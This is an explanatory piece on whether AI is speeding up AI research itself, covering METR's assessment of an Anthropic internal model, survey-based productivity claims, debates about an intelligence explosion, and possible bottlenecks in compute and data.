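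In October 2026, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure for a model a few months older. Cunningham and colleagues' condition requires productivity to rise by 15% per point, so a doubling would meet it if the newer model scored no more than about five points higher. But METR treated these replies as very weak evidence. They came from informal polls, and making each person faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

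*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises the argument of Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, that models will soon improve at AI research as they did at mathematics. They went from unreliable addition to solving famous problems within about three years, and he thinks AI research similarly rewards persistence and has plenty of easy improvements left. The comparison is fair for code that a computer can test in minutes, but weaker for training methods, because testing one requires a training run, which takes far more time and computing power than checking a proof.

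The same article describes the opposing argument of economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They accept that progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has required more research spending, and conclude that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. Both sides could be right, because spending has grown so quickly that progress can speed up even as each unit costs more.

Revenue may also create a feedback loop. Better models bring in more money to spend on chips and data, which make better models. Cunningham and colleagues think this is already happening within AI companies. It could relieve the shortage of compute that holds back the research loop, though the pace would then depend partly on factories, power stations and investors. Training data can create a similar loop. Sunehag notes that companies now pay experts to turn their knowledge into automatically scored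 practice tasks, and that better models help prepare more of these tasks.

METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion, and Infobae reports that METR's view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's findings. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that the pace could by default speed up further.

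None of the published figures shows how much of the acceleration comes from finding and organising information. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI as a whole, and the same models search the literature, write the code and run the experiments. A laboratory could find out by removing its agents' access to stored papers and notes on randomly chosen projects and seeing how much the work slowed down.

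More data may not settle the larger dispute over whether AI progress will accelerate or level off. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, found no consensus, partly because experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works. Anthropic's doubling could have been predicted both by someone who thinks experiments are the bottleneck, as a one-off gain from automating code, and by someone who expects an intelligence explosion, as the early part of a rising curve.
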